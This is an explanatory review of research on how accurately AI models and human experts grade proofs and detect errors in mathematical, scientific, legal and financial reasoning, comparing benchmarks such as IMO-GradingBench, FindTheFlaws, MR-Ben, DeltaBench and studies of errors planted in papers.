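κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two grades for each proof) / (average squared difference when every grade from one grader is paired with every grade from the other)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives about 0. The formula squares the differences, so one four-point disagreement counts as much as sixteen one-point disagreements.

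Suppose that experts give four proofs 0, 2, 5 and 7 points. A model that gives them 2, 3, 7 and 7 has κ = 1 − 2.25/14 = 0.84. A more lenient model that gives them 5, 6, 7 and 7 has κ = 1 − 11.25/15.5 = 0.27. The lenient model puts the proofs in almost the right order, and its grades correlate with the experts' at 0.95, but it gives far too much credit to bad proofs.

This difference may explain two seemingly conflicting accounts of IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs with expert grades. Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025. Barkallah and colleagues cite it for the finding that Gemini Deep Think graded proofs with only 50% accuracy, despite having reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the finding that automatic grades correlate well with human ones. Both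 can be true, because a grader can rank proofs well and still give many of them the wrong mark.

On Trojan-Bench, two human experts who graded independently agreed with a κ of 0.76. Their grades matched on 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), which includes graduate-level proofs in graph theory, κ between pairs of human graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83.

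None of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested reached 0.76. The table shows seven of them. Each model graded every solution 16 times, and the figures use its average grade, rounded to a whole number. "Bias" is how many points too high (+) or too low (−) the grades were on average.

| Model | κ with reference solution and marking scheme | Bias | κ without them | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
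| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |

When given the reference solution and marking scheme, the best model came fairly close to the experts. The gap of 0.07 is uncertain because there were only six source problems. Without the solution and marking scheme, the best κ was 0.53. This figure is more relevant to new mathematics, which has no marking scheme. The study did not include the newest frontier models, which may do better.

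### What the graders missed

Some models graded worse when they had the marking scheme. One USAMO problem asks for a proof that a ring of cupcakes can be shared so that everyone is satisfied. The reference solution links people to segments of the ring, while a flawed version links them to individual cupcakes. This mistake invalidates the rest of the proof, and the human grade was 0. Without the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 identified the faulty construction and gave the flawed version an average of 0.69 points, but with the scheme it gave full marks every time.

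Ospanov and colleagues think that weaker models use the marking scheme as a checklist. The scheme awards points for using Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, and the flawed proof mentions the theorem. GPT-5 Mini identified that this part of the proof relied on a faulty definition but still gave it partial credit. In cases like this, the model has detected the error but not worked out its consequences, so a wrong grade does not always mean that the model missed the error.

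Stronger models made similar mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro gave another version of the cupcake proof an average of 5.25 points, although the human grade was 0. It deducted points for the bad definition but gave full credit for the later steps that depended on it. In another proof, it treated an indexing error in a sum as a typo and awarded 7 points in all 16 runs. The human graders considered the error a real gap and gave the proof 5 points.

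For Gemini 3 Pro, a majority vote over 16 grading runs was about as accurate as a single run, because its mistakes were highly correlated across runs. It gave the same grade in all 16 runs for 38 of the 48 solutions.

Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then score the arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's κ from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from +1.38 to +0.34. Part of the improvement came from stricter grading, because the method chooses the lower grade when two arguments tie. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best grader, κ rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

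The errors planted in USAMO solutions seem to have been harder to grade than natural ones. Given the marking scheme, Qwen3.5-27B had a κ of 0.36 on these solutions, but 0.80 on ProofBench, a set of model-written proofs graded by experts. Without the scheme, its κ was −0.11 on the planted errors and 0.49 on ProofBench. If training had already removed the obvious natural errors, one would expect the remaining ones to be harder to grade than planted errors.

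There are at least two possible explanations. A solution made by planting errors in a reference solution still closely resembles the reference, which may mislead a grader. κ also tends to be higher when grades are widely spread, as in a set with many excellent and many very poor proofs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which kind of error is easier to detect.

### The Ramanujan Challenge

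The Ramanujan Challenge, which Sorani and colleagues ran in July and August 2026, tested models on new research mathematics by having them try to prove ten formulas involving constants such as π and e. The organisers had unpublished proofs of eight, and the other two were open conjectures. Anyone can check the formulas numerically, so the only hard question is whether the proofs are right.

Participants made 228 submissions, containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. Most or all of the participants had used AI. Sorani and colleagues excluded superseded versions and submissions that did not address a specific problem. For the eight questions with known proofs, this left 137 written proofs, 120 of them with supporting code.

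Human reviewers labelled each proof and each set of code as correct, partial or having major issues. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then did the same, first on their own and later with a checking pipeline. The pipeline ran the code, had the model summarise the proof and the code separately and list the problems in each, and compared the two summaries. The model then gave its verdict.

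| | Proofs, no pipeline | Proofs, pipeline | Code, no pipeline | Code, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdict | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Agreement from always giving the most common verdict | 39.4% | 39.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Verdicts of "correct" on work that was not, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The models agreed with the reviewers much more often on proofs than a fixed guess would. Without the pipeline, they did no better on code than a program that always answered "partial". The pipeline made all three models more accurate on code. One likely reason is that running the code reveals some faults that are hard to see by reading it, but Sorani and colleagues did not test the parts of the pipeline separately.

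The table shows false positives as a share of all verdicts, which understates how often the models accepted flawed work. Of the 137 proofs, 83 were partial or had major issues. If these count as flawed, the models detected about 88% of flawed proofs without the pipeline and 92% with it. For code, the detection rate rose from about 70% to 85% with the pipeline.

For proofs, the pipeline increased false alarms along with detection. The models rejected 28.4% of the correct proofs without the pipeline and 35.8% with it. The detection and false alarm rates give a d′, the signal detection measure of sensitivity, of about 1.8 in both cases, so the pipeline made the models stricter about proofs without improving their ability to distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones.

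The human verdicts also have limitations. One person reviewed each part of a submission. Except when judging Lean code, the reviewers read AI-generated summaries and lists of possible problems before deciding, and they used OpenAI's Codex in their checks. They still read the proofs in full, but the AI summaries may have pushed their verdicts towards the models'. If so, the models would agree with a fully independent expert less often than the table suggests. However, none of the three graders was its maker's strongest model, and a stronger model might agree with experts more often.

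### What a proof checker settles

Many participants submitted proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof states the theorem and every step in code, and a small trusted program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the stated axioms and earlier results. If the check succeeds and the proof has no gaps or added assumptions, the theorem as written in Lean is true, regardless of how long the proof is or how plausible its argument seems.

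A person must still check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone could therefore write a valid Lean proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Research problems often need new definitions, and a small mistake in one can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

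A reviewer must also look for unproved assumptions. Lean lets authors mark a gap in an unfinished proof with the word "sorry" or declare a statement to be an axiom. Both are easy to find automatically. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the reviewers judged none of the Lean submissions with such placeholders to be correct.

Of the Lean submissions without placeholders, 58% were judged correct. The rest could fail because the code did not compile, proved only part of the result, or used definitions that did not match the problem. Of the four Lean submissions on the first of the two open conjectures, one was a complete and correct proof, one proved only partial results, and two had major problems and never stated the theorem in Lean.

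Checking a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than checking a long proof. Writing the Lean version takes the most work. Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, partly because Lean's libraries do not yet cover many areas. AI is reducing this work in at least some areas. During the two-month Ramanujan Challenge, participants produced correct Lean proofs for six of the eight questions and for the conjecture.

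A correct Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the accompanying written proof may still contain errors. The two may use different arguments, or the Lean version may repair a gap that remains in the text. A failed attempt to formalise a proof does not show that the proof is wrong, since Lean's library may lack a result the proof needs. Lean can therefore replace the search for errors when people only need to know whether a theorem is true, but someone still has to read the written proof to check whether its reasoning is sound.

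## Errors labelled by experts in several subjects

Detection rates from separate studies of mathematics, medicine and law are hard to compare because the studies usually also differ in their checkers, instructions and scoring. A few studies partly avoid this problem by giving the same checkers flawed reasoning from several subjects. The most useful is FindTheFlaws, which Recchia and colleagues released in 2025, because it also includes scores for human experts.

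### The FindTheFlaws datasets

FindTheFlaws consists of five datasets. One of them, CELS, has separate parts on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a grammar modelled on formal logic.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 model-written solutions to medical exam questions | Natural errors, on questions chosen because models got them wrong |
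| GPQA Diamond Plus | 382 solutions to graduate-level science questions | Experts wrote the flawed solutions |
| Modified TheoremQA | 190 solutions to questions that require a theorem | Models planted the errors and people reviewed them |
| Python650 | 633 programs, each with one argument that it is correct and one that it is not | Models wrote the arguments, so one of each pair defends the wrong verdict |
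| CELS Law | 40 model-written solutions (522 sentences) | Three experts marked every sentence |
| CELS Surgery | 212 model-written solutions (2,282 sentences) | Two experts marked every sentence |
| CELS Lojban | 120 model-written solutions (1,218 sentences) | Two experts marked every sentence |

Adversarial MedQA is harder than ordinary medical reasoning because of how its questions were selected. It over-represents mistakes that models tend to accept as correct, and 72% of its solutions are flawed.

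CELS may be easier than ordinary material because Recchia and colleagues excluded from the tests any sentence without a clear verdict. Reviewers disagreed about roughly 20% of the sentences in law and surgery and 16% in Lojban. Someone checking real legal or surgical reasoning would have to judge the unclear sentences too.

### How experts scored

The table shows how well experts did when they checked the material themselves. The detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from the accuracies, F1 scores and sample sizes that Recchia and colleagues report. The last column is the share of all flawed items for which the expert named the right error.

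| Dataset | Verdict accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.577 | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| CELS Law | 0.895 | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| CELS Surgery | 0.911 | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| CELS Lojban | 0.923 | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Python650 (programs) | 0.984 | at least 97% | at most 3% | not tested |

Accuracy differs by 33 percentage points between Adversarial MedQA and CELS Surgery, although both are medical. Accuracies on the three CELS sets, which cover law, surgery and Lojban, are within 3 points of each other, although the subjects have little in common. The CELS sets share a format and a labelling method, which seem to have affected accuracy more than the subject did.

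Several differences could explain the gap between the two medical sets. The Adversarial MedQA score comes from a single clinician who judged whole solutions to questions chosen for their difficulty. The CELS Surgery score comes from the majority vote of three clinicians on single sentences on which the original reviewers had agreed. The single clinician was also too lenient for a set with so many errors, where calling every solution flawed would have given an accuracy of 0.72.

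Law experts named the right error in only about 72% of the flawed sentences they caught, while the Lojban expert did so in every sentence they correctly flagged. An explanation counted as right only if it matched the expert's description on file. One likely reason for the gap is that a lawyer can describe a bad legal argument in several ways, whereas a broken grammatical rule has one natural description.

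### How models scored

In the 2025 tests, models read a solution, called it correct or flawed, and described any error they found. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates for three of the five models, taken from the study's appendix.

| Dataset | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: detected | False alarms | o3-mini: detected | False alarms | GPT-4o: detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 79% | 5% | 78% | 0% | 48% | 2% |
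| GPQA Diamond Plus | 92% | 42% | 96% | 45% | 75% | 34% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95% | 32% | 99% | 23% | 82% | 29% |
| Python650 (programs) | 93% | 19% | 98% | 3% | 58% | 18% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the smallest share of errors in medicine, but it also raised only three false alarms among 62 sound medical solutions. Its sensitivity (d′), which accounts for both rates, was highest in medicine, at about 2.5, compared with 2.4 for Python, 2.1 for theorem questions and 1.6 for graduate science. The medical figure is imprecise because it depends on so few false alarms; with six instead of three, it would be about 2.1.

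Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, shows the same pattern more clearly. It detected 96% of errors in graduate science, up from 56% in medicine, because it flagged most of the science reasoning as wrong. Its false-alarm rate also rose, from 6% to 62%, and its d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.4.

Recchia and colleagues do not explain why the models were much stricter in science. A model that cannot solve a graduate-level question may treat any difference from its own attempt as an error. On the medical questions, which models tend to get wrong, a model may have learned the same misconception that led to a flawed solution, and so accept that solution.

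Models often rejected a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed science solutions but named the right error in 53%. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 24% of the flawed medical solutions and named the right error in 5%. Some of these rejections were probably lucky, especially where the false-alarm rate was high.

### Where the ranking of models changed

The best model depended on the subject. In medicine, o3-mini named the right error in 66% of flawed solutions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 54%. On theorem questions, o3-mini scored 75% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%. The two models scored about the same in graduate science and Python. On CELS Law, o3-mini did unusually badly at naming errors, while the Claude models did well.

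The result in law is less certain than the others. CELS Law has only 40 solutions, so the margins of error are wide. The LLM judge that compared each explanation with the expert's was also a Claude model. Recchia and colleagues note that the judge may favour certain styles of explanation. This could have helped the other Claude models, although a general bias would not explain why o3-mini did well in medicine and badly in law.

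In the 2026 version of the study, Recchia and colleagues added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The table compares the best model on each dataset with the human expert.

| Dataset | Best model: right error named | Expert: right error named |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80% | 34% |
| Python650: arguments for the wrong verdict | 77% | 60% |
| Python650: arguments for the right verdict | 40% | 26% |
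| CELS Law | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| CELS Lojban | 87% | 87% |

In 2025, the human expert outperformed the models most clearly in Lojban, where every model tested scored well below the expert. By the 2026 version, o3 had caught up, but the other models still trailed. Lojban has strict rules but few speakers, so models have probably seen little of it in training. If so, checking Lojban would be hard for them, even though it is easy for anyone who knows the rules.

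There are no human scores for the graduate science and theorem questions. As a substitute, the researchers gave o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's for 79% of the science solutions and 91% of the theorem solutions, compared with 69% and 87% for the best model without the correct solution. Even with the correct solution, the labels left room for disagreement about which error came first.

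All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but it is unclear whether the gaps between subjects would shrink.

### Flawed arguments for the right verdict

The hardest task in FindTheFlaws involved arguments that reached the right verdict about a Python program for a bad reason. Suppose a program fails on negative numbers, and an argument says it is wrong because a loop stops one item too early, when the loop actually works. A checker who tests the program will find that it fails, and may then accept the argument without examining the loop.

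Experts identified the right error in 60% of arguments for the wrong verdict but only 26% of flawed arguments for the right one. The rates were 61% and 19% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 60% and 24% for o3-mini. The subject and the kind of text were the same in both cases. Reading through the failures, Recchia and colleagues found that both models and people often missed subtle errors when the argument reached the right verdict. They also note that experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some labels may be debatable.

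The dataset has 633 arguments for the right verdict, one for each program, and its sample sizes imply that 314 of them were flawed.

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports a similar share for the ordinary answers of small models. The study collected 10,734 chains of thought from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16, which makes its final answer correct.

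Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that Advani classed as flawed. The average was 51% for school science questions, 55% for grade-school mathematics and 68% for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

These percentages depend heavily on how Advani defined "flawed". Three LLM judges gave each step a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, and a chain counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, as does a two-step solution with one partly flawed step. But a six-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.83 and does not count as flawed. No experts labelled the chains, so the judges' mistakes also affect the percentages.

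The study mainly measures how common flawed reasoning is, but Advani also trained a small classifier to predict the judges' labels. It found 87% of the chains they had called flawed. This shows that a program that needs little compute can imitate the judges, but it would also learn to overlook errors that they consistently missed.

If flawed reasoning behind right answers is common and hard to detect, tests that include only solutions with wrong answers will overstate how well checkers find errors. The overstatement could be largest on questions with few possible answers, where flawed reasoning can easily reach the right one.

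### Earlier comparisons

Other researchers had compared error detection across subjects before FindTheFlaws, mostly with weaker models. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a collection of errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B made on several kinds of task. Detectors built on 12 models did poorly at spotting these errors.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a larger test set from the same year, covers seven subjects. It contains 5,975 solutions by three models, and trained annotators with university degrees marked the first error in each. The errors are natural, and the same three models and labelling procedure produced the data for every subject. This makes MR-Ben better suited than FindTheFlaws to comparing subjects.

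Zeng and colleagues gave each checker a score from 0 to 100 that combines its verdicts, how well it located the first error and how well it explained that error. GPT-4o was a leading general-purpose model at the time, and OpenAI had trained o1-mini and o1-preview to reason at length before answering.

| Subject | Share of solutions that were sound | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
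| Mathematics | 16% | 42.6 | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Coding | 31% | 56.5 | 55.1 | 65.1 |
| Physics | 48% | 45.5 | 56.0 | 62.2 |
| Chemistry | 45% | 48.2 | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| Medicine | 31% | 47.9 | 45.9 | 54.3 |
| Biology | 60% | 48.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 |
| Logic | 51% | 31.9 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

In mathematics, o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points, but it was slightly behind in coding, medicine, biology and logic. A comparison on mathematics alone would therefore have badly overestimated how well o1-mini does against GPT-4o in those other subjects.

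A single model's scores in different subjects are harder to compare, because they depend on the share of solutions that are sound. One part of the score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well verdicts agree with labels. A checker with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would get a coefficient of 0.71 in biology but only 0.56 in mathematics, because so few of the mathematics solutions are sound. The o1 models scored highest in mathematics despite this disadvantage.

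Zeng and colleagues also told the checking models that every solution was wrong. Llama 3 70B then located the first error in 35% of solutions, up from 15%. GPT-4 Turbo barely improved, from 41% to 42%. The weaker model could apparently find many errors that it missed without this hint.

### Long chains of thought

MR-Ben's solutions average about 300 words. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on much longer text. Their test set, DeltaBench, has 1,236 chains of thought from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, averaging about 4,400 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). They first used automatic checks to pick out chains that probably contained errors. Annotators with postgraduate degrees then labelled every section, and checkers had to find all the flawed ones.

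The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, had a standard F1 of only 41 out of 100. o1-preview scored 22 in mathematics, 28 in programming, 33 in the natural sciences and 36 in general reasoning, a category that includes logic problems. This order is the reverse of the one in MR-Ben, where mathematics was its best subject and logic its worst.

Mathematics is the easiest subject for o1-preview to check on one test set and the hardest on the other. The two sets differ in the length and difficulty of the reasoning, the models that wrote it and the scoring, and any of these differences could have caused the reversal.

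He and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, and the mix differed between subjects.

| Subject | Most common types of error |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning (25%), understanding the problem (16%), calculation (15%) |
| Programming | Reasoning (22%), formal errors (17%), understanding (13%) |
| Physics, chemistry and biology | Understanding (20%), knowledge (17%), reasoning (17%) |
| General reasoning | Reasoning (43%), understanding (19%) |

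Most checkers recognised calculation errors best and strategy errors worst. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. This supports the idea that the kind of error affects detection, but the mix of errors cannot fully explain the differences between subjects. Most of the general-purpose checkers scored lowest in mathematics, even though calculation errors were especially common there, which should have made the subject easier.

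Length is another possible cause. General-purpose models did markedly worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The scores of process reward models, which evaluate one section at a time, varied less with length but were lower overall.

### Predicting wrong answers from reasoning

*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) presents R2PE, a test set covering eight existing question sets in mathematics, physics, common sense, fact checking and general knowledge. For each question, a model wrote five chains of thought, and the most common answer became its final one. The task was to predict whether that final answer was wrong, and no expert marked the reasoning.

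The simplest method counts how many of the five chains agree on the answer. Xu and colleagues also compared the chains' text, using a small model that detects when one passage contradicts another. In one example, four of the five chains said a Canadian actor was American, but the text comparison detected that the chains disagreed about who the actor was.

Adding the comparison raised F1 by 5.1 points on average. The gains were 7.0 and 9.8 points on the two sets of general-knowledge questions, compared with 4.2 and 3.5 on the two sets of mathematics problems. One explanation is that invented facts tend to differ from one chain to the next, so the chains contradict each other. Wrong calculations may produce fewer plain contradictions.

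The F1 scores are a poor guide to where errors are harder to detect, because F1 here rises with the share of answers that are wrong. A program that called every answer wrong would have an F1 of 18 if 10% of answers were wrong and 75 if 60% were. The average F1 was lowest for grade-school mathematics, at 58, and highest for competition mathematics, at 81, but models also get more of the competition problems wrong.

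### Different failures in different subjects

A checker can also score similarly in two subjects but fail in different ways. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, classified the mistakes of a small verifier that decides whether a document supports a claim.

- On general claims, from sources such as news and dialogue, the most common failure was to accept a claim because it used the same words as the document. This accounted for 5.3% of all examples.
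- On scientific claims, 41% of the mistakes came from excessive caution. The verifier rejected one true statement about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. Another 33% involved negation or the order of events.
- On mathematical claims, 43% of the mistakes were failures of arithmetic and 25% came from excessive caution.

A verifier misses errors when it accepts false claims because their wording resembles the document's, and it raises false alarms when it is too cautious. A stricter verifier should miss fewer of these errors, but it would do even worse on scientific claims.

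This verifier had only 1 billion parameters, and a larger model would make fewer arithmetic mistakes. It also checked claims against documents, which is simpler than checking a chain of thought. Still, its errors in science were in the same direction as those of the much larger models in FindTheFlaws, which also rejected many sound scientific solutions.

### Separating the subject from everything else

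A fair comparison of subjects would keep the difficulty, types of error and method of construction the same. But in FindTheFlaws, the method of construction varies by subject. If checkers do worse in medicine, the data cannot show whether the cause is the subject itself or the selection of questions.

MR-Ben solves this problem by using the same procedure for every subject, but its questions are not equally hard. The models that wrote the solutions were right far more often in biology than in mathematics. The kinds of errors may therefore differ between subjects, because a model's mistakes on questions it can almost answer are unlikely to resemble its mistakes on questions far beyond its ability. DeltaBench sampled questions across a range of difficulty and recorded the type of each error, but its checkers' scores for each subject combine all the types.

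Researchers could separate some of these factors with existing data. They could compare calculation errors in mathematics with those in physics, using only questions that the checker solves about equally often, and report false alarms for both. Each group would still contain few errors, and a handful of subjects is a small sample for general conclusions. The comparison would also work only for errors that occur naturally in both subjects. To compare the same error in many texts, researchers have to plant it.

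## Errors planted in scientific papers and financial statements

Researchers who plant errors can choose the location, type and severity of each one. They can also run the checker on an unaltered copy of each text to see what it flags when there are no planted errors.

Whoever plants the errors also chooses them, so the mix may differ from the one authors produce by accident. A planted error may also be easier or harder to notice than a natural one of the same kind, and it can leave traces, such as a number with more decimal places than the numbers around it. The detection rate therefore depends on the planting method as well as the checker, as it does for errors planted in olympiad proofs.

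Most of the texts in these studies are scientific papers and company documents that people wrote. The studies therefore measure how well models check a text, but provide little evidence about the errors in models' own reasoning. One exception is a study of financial answers, which uses text that models wrote.

### Natural errors for precision, planted errors for detection

Nobody has a complete list of the natural errors in published papers, so experts cannot measure a checker's detection rate, which is the share of those errors it finds. They can still measure its precision by judging whether each error it flags is real.

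In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of error to get both figures. Their checker calls GPT-5 once to list objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, and again to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal.

The researchers measured precision by reviewing all 316 flags in 60 of the papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They measured detection by planting 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker found 60.0% of these errors. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%), but the difference could be due to chance because each category had only about 20 errors.

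The checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper. If 83.2% of flags are right, and those correct flags cover 60.0% of the real mistakes, a rough estimate is 6.5 mistakes per published paper.

This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones. Natural errors in published papers may be harder to find, because the authors and reviewers missed them. If so, the checker would miss more of them, and the true number would be higher than estimated. The precision may also not apply to all 2,500 papers, because the researchers chose the 60 from papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious.

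### Errors selected for difficulty

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set out to plant errors that are hard to find. They started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held.

Each model then discarded the errors it rated as too easy, searched the altered papers for the rest, and discarded any it found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. The final test has 713 paper-error pairs. Human annotators read 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid. Most of the other eight restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper.

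Five models then searched the papers, and each could return up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance.

| Model | Error in first passage | Error in first three | Error in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

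The last column partly reflects how many passages each model returned. GPT-5 and DeepSeek usually returned nine, and Gemini returned four. The models' results were much closer when only the first three passages counted. Xi and colleagues did not run the models on unaltered papers, so the models' false-alarm rates are unknown.

The scores are low largely because of how the errors were selected. Of the errors it had planted, Gemini found about 47% of those that reached the filtering stage and 23% of those that remained in the finished test. The conditions also differed, since during filtering Gemini had the papers' source files and was told that someone had broken a claim.

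The errors GPT-5 planted were harder for all five models to detect than Gemini's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, found 25.0% of Gemini's errors and 15.5% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 may invent subtler errors, or it may be better at removing the easy ones.

GPT-5 found 60.0% of the planted errors in the test by Bianchi and colleagues but 39.1% in the test by Xi and colleagues, although both used machine-learning papers. Bianchi and colleagues included miscalculations and formula typos that take little expertise to spot, while Xi and colleagues tried to remove easy errors. The two tests also used different scoring. The 21-point gap, for the same model and field, is as large as many of the gaps between subjects in other studies.

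### Astrophysics and machine learning

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* compares two scientific fields. The researchers took 15 astrophysics papers from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from one day in July. Both dates are later than the training data of every model they used. They kept a clean copy of each paper and made three flawed copies, which covered three levels of severity. Each flawed copy normally had one error of each of four types. There were 357 errors in total, 177 in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

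These are some of the errors planted in the astrophysics papers.

| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A result quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | An upper limit from earlier work becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A count in a table changes from 47,279 to 47,269 | Two parts of a whole are 40% and 75% |
| Mathematics | A minor term in a formula changes sign | A formula adds a mass to quantities that have no units |
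| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract contradicts the results |

The researchers tested twelve systems. Six were single calls to a model, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a structured prompt of about 5,900 words explaining what to check and how. Two were versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run programs and download papers. The researchers also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies and has separate modules for citations, mathematics and numbers.

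| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, plain prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, structured prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, structured prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, plain prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
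| Claude Code, structured prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

The other three were reviewing systems from outside groups. One found 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics, the only field where the researchers ran it. The other two, small open models trained to review papers, found less than 3% in either field.

With the plain prompt, the best and worst of the three frontier models differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. Each model's results differed by at most 7 points between the two fields. Part of the gap between models may come from how they interpreted the request. A referee report normally assesses a paper's merits, so a model could detect a wrong digit and leave it out. The structured prompt helped Gemini most and roughly halved the gap.

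The structured prompt also made the difference between fields larger. GPT-5.5 gained less than 1 point in astrophysics and 17 in machine learning.

### Types of error and the use of tools

For the strongest single model, the type of error mattered more than the field.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5, structured: astrophysics | Machine learning | Skepthical: astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
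| Citation | 18% | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

GPT-5.5's detection rate varied by 61 points between error types within astrophysics, but for any one type other than citations, it differed by 12 to 16 points between the fields. This supports the idea that detection depends more on what a checker needs in order to see an error than on the subject.

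In astrophysics, with the structured prompt, Claude Code, which can use tools, found 12 percentage points more of the number errors and 16 percentage points more of the mathematical errors than a single call to the same model. The two did not differ significantly on citation errors or general errors. In machine learning, where the papers have fewer equations, tools did not significantly affect detection of any error type.

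Systems with access to tools did not always use them. Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did. With the plain prompt, it also wrote no programs and found fewer errors than the single call. Skepthical, which always retrieves the papers for the citations it selects, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%.

Skepthical and Claude Code were the best systems on different types of error, and whether one found an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% of the number errors and Claude Code found 91%, so together they would have found about 98%.

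An error's severity only roughly predicted how hard it was to detect. In astrophysics papers, the stronger systems detected on average 9% of subtle citation errors and 24% of blatant ones. In machine learning papers, they detected 71% of subtle general errors, 45% of middle-level ones and 81% of blatant ones. The subtle errors in this group were often typos, which are easy to see, while the middle-level errors included references to evidence that the paper never presents.

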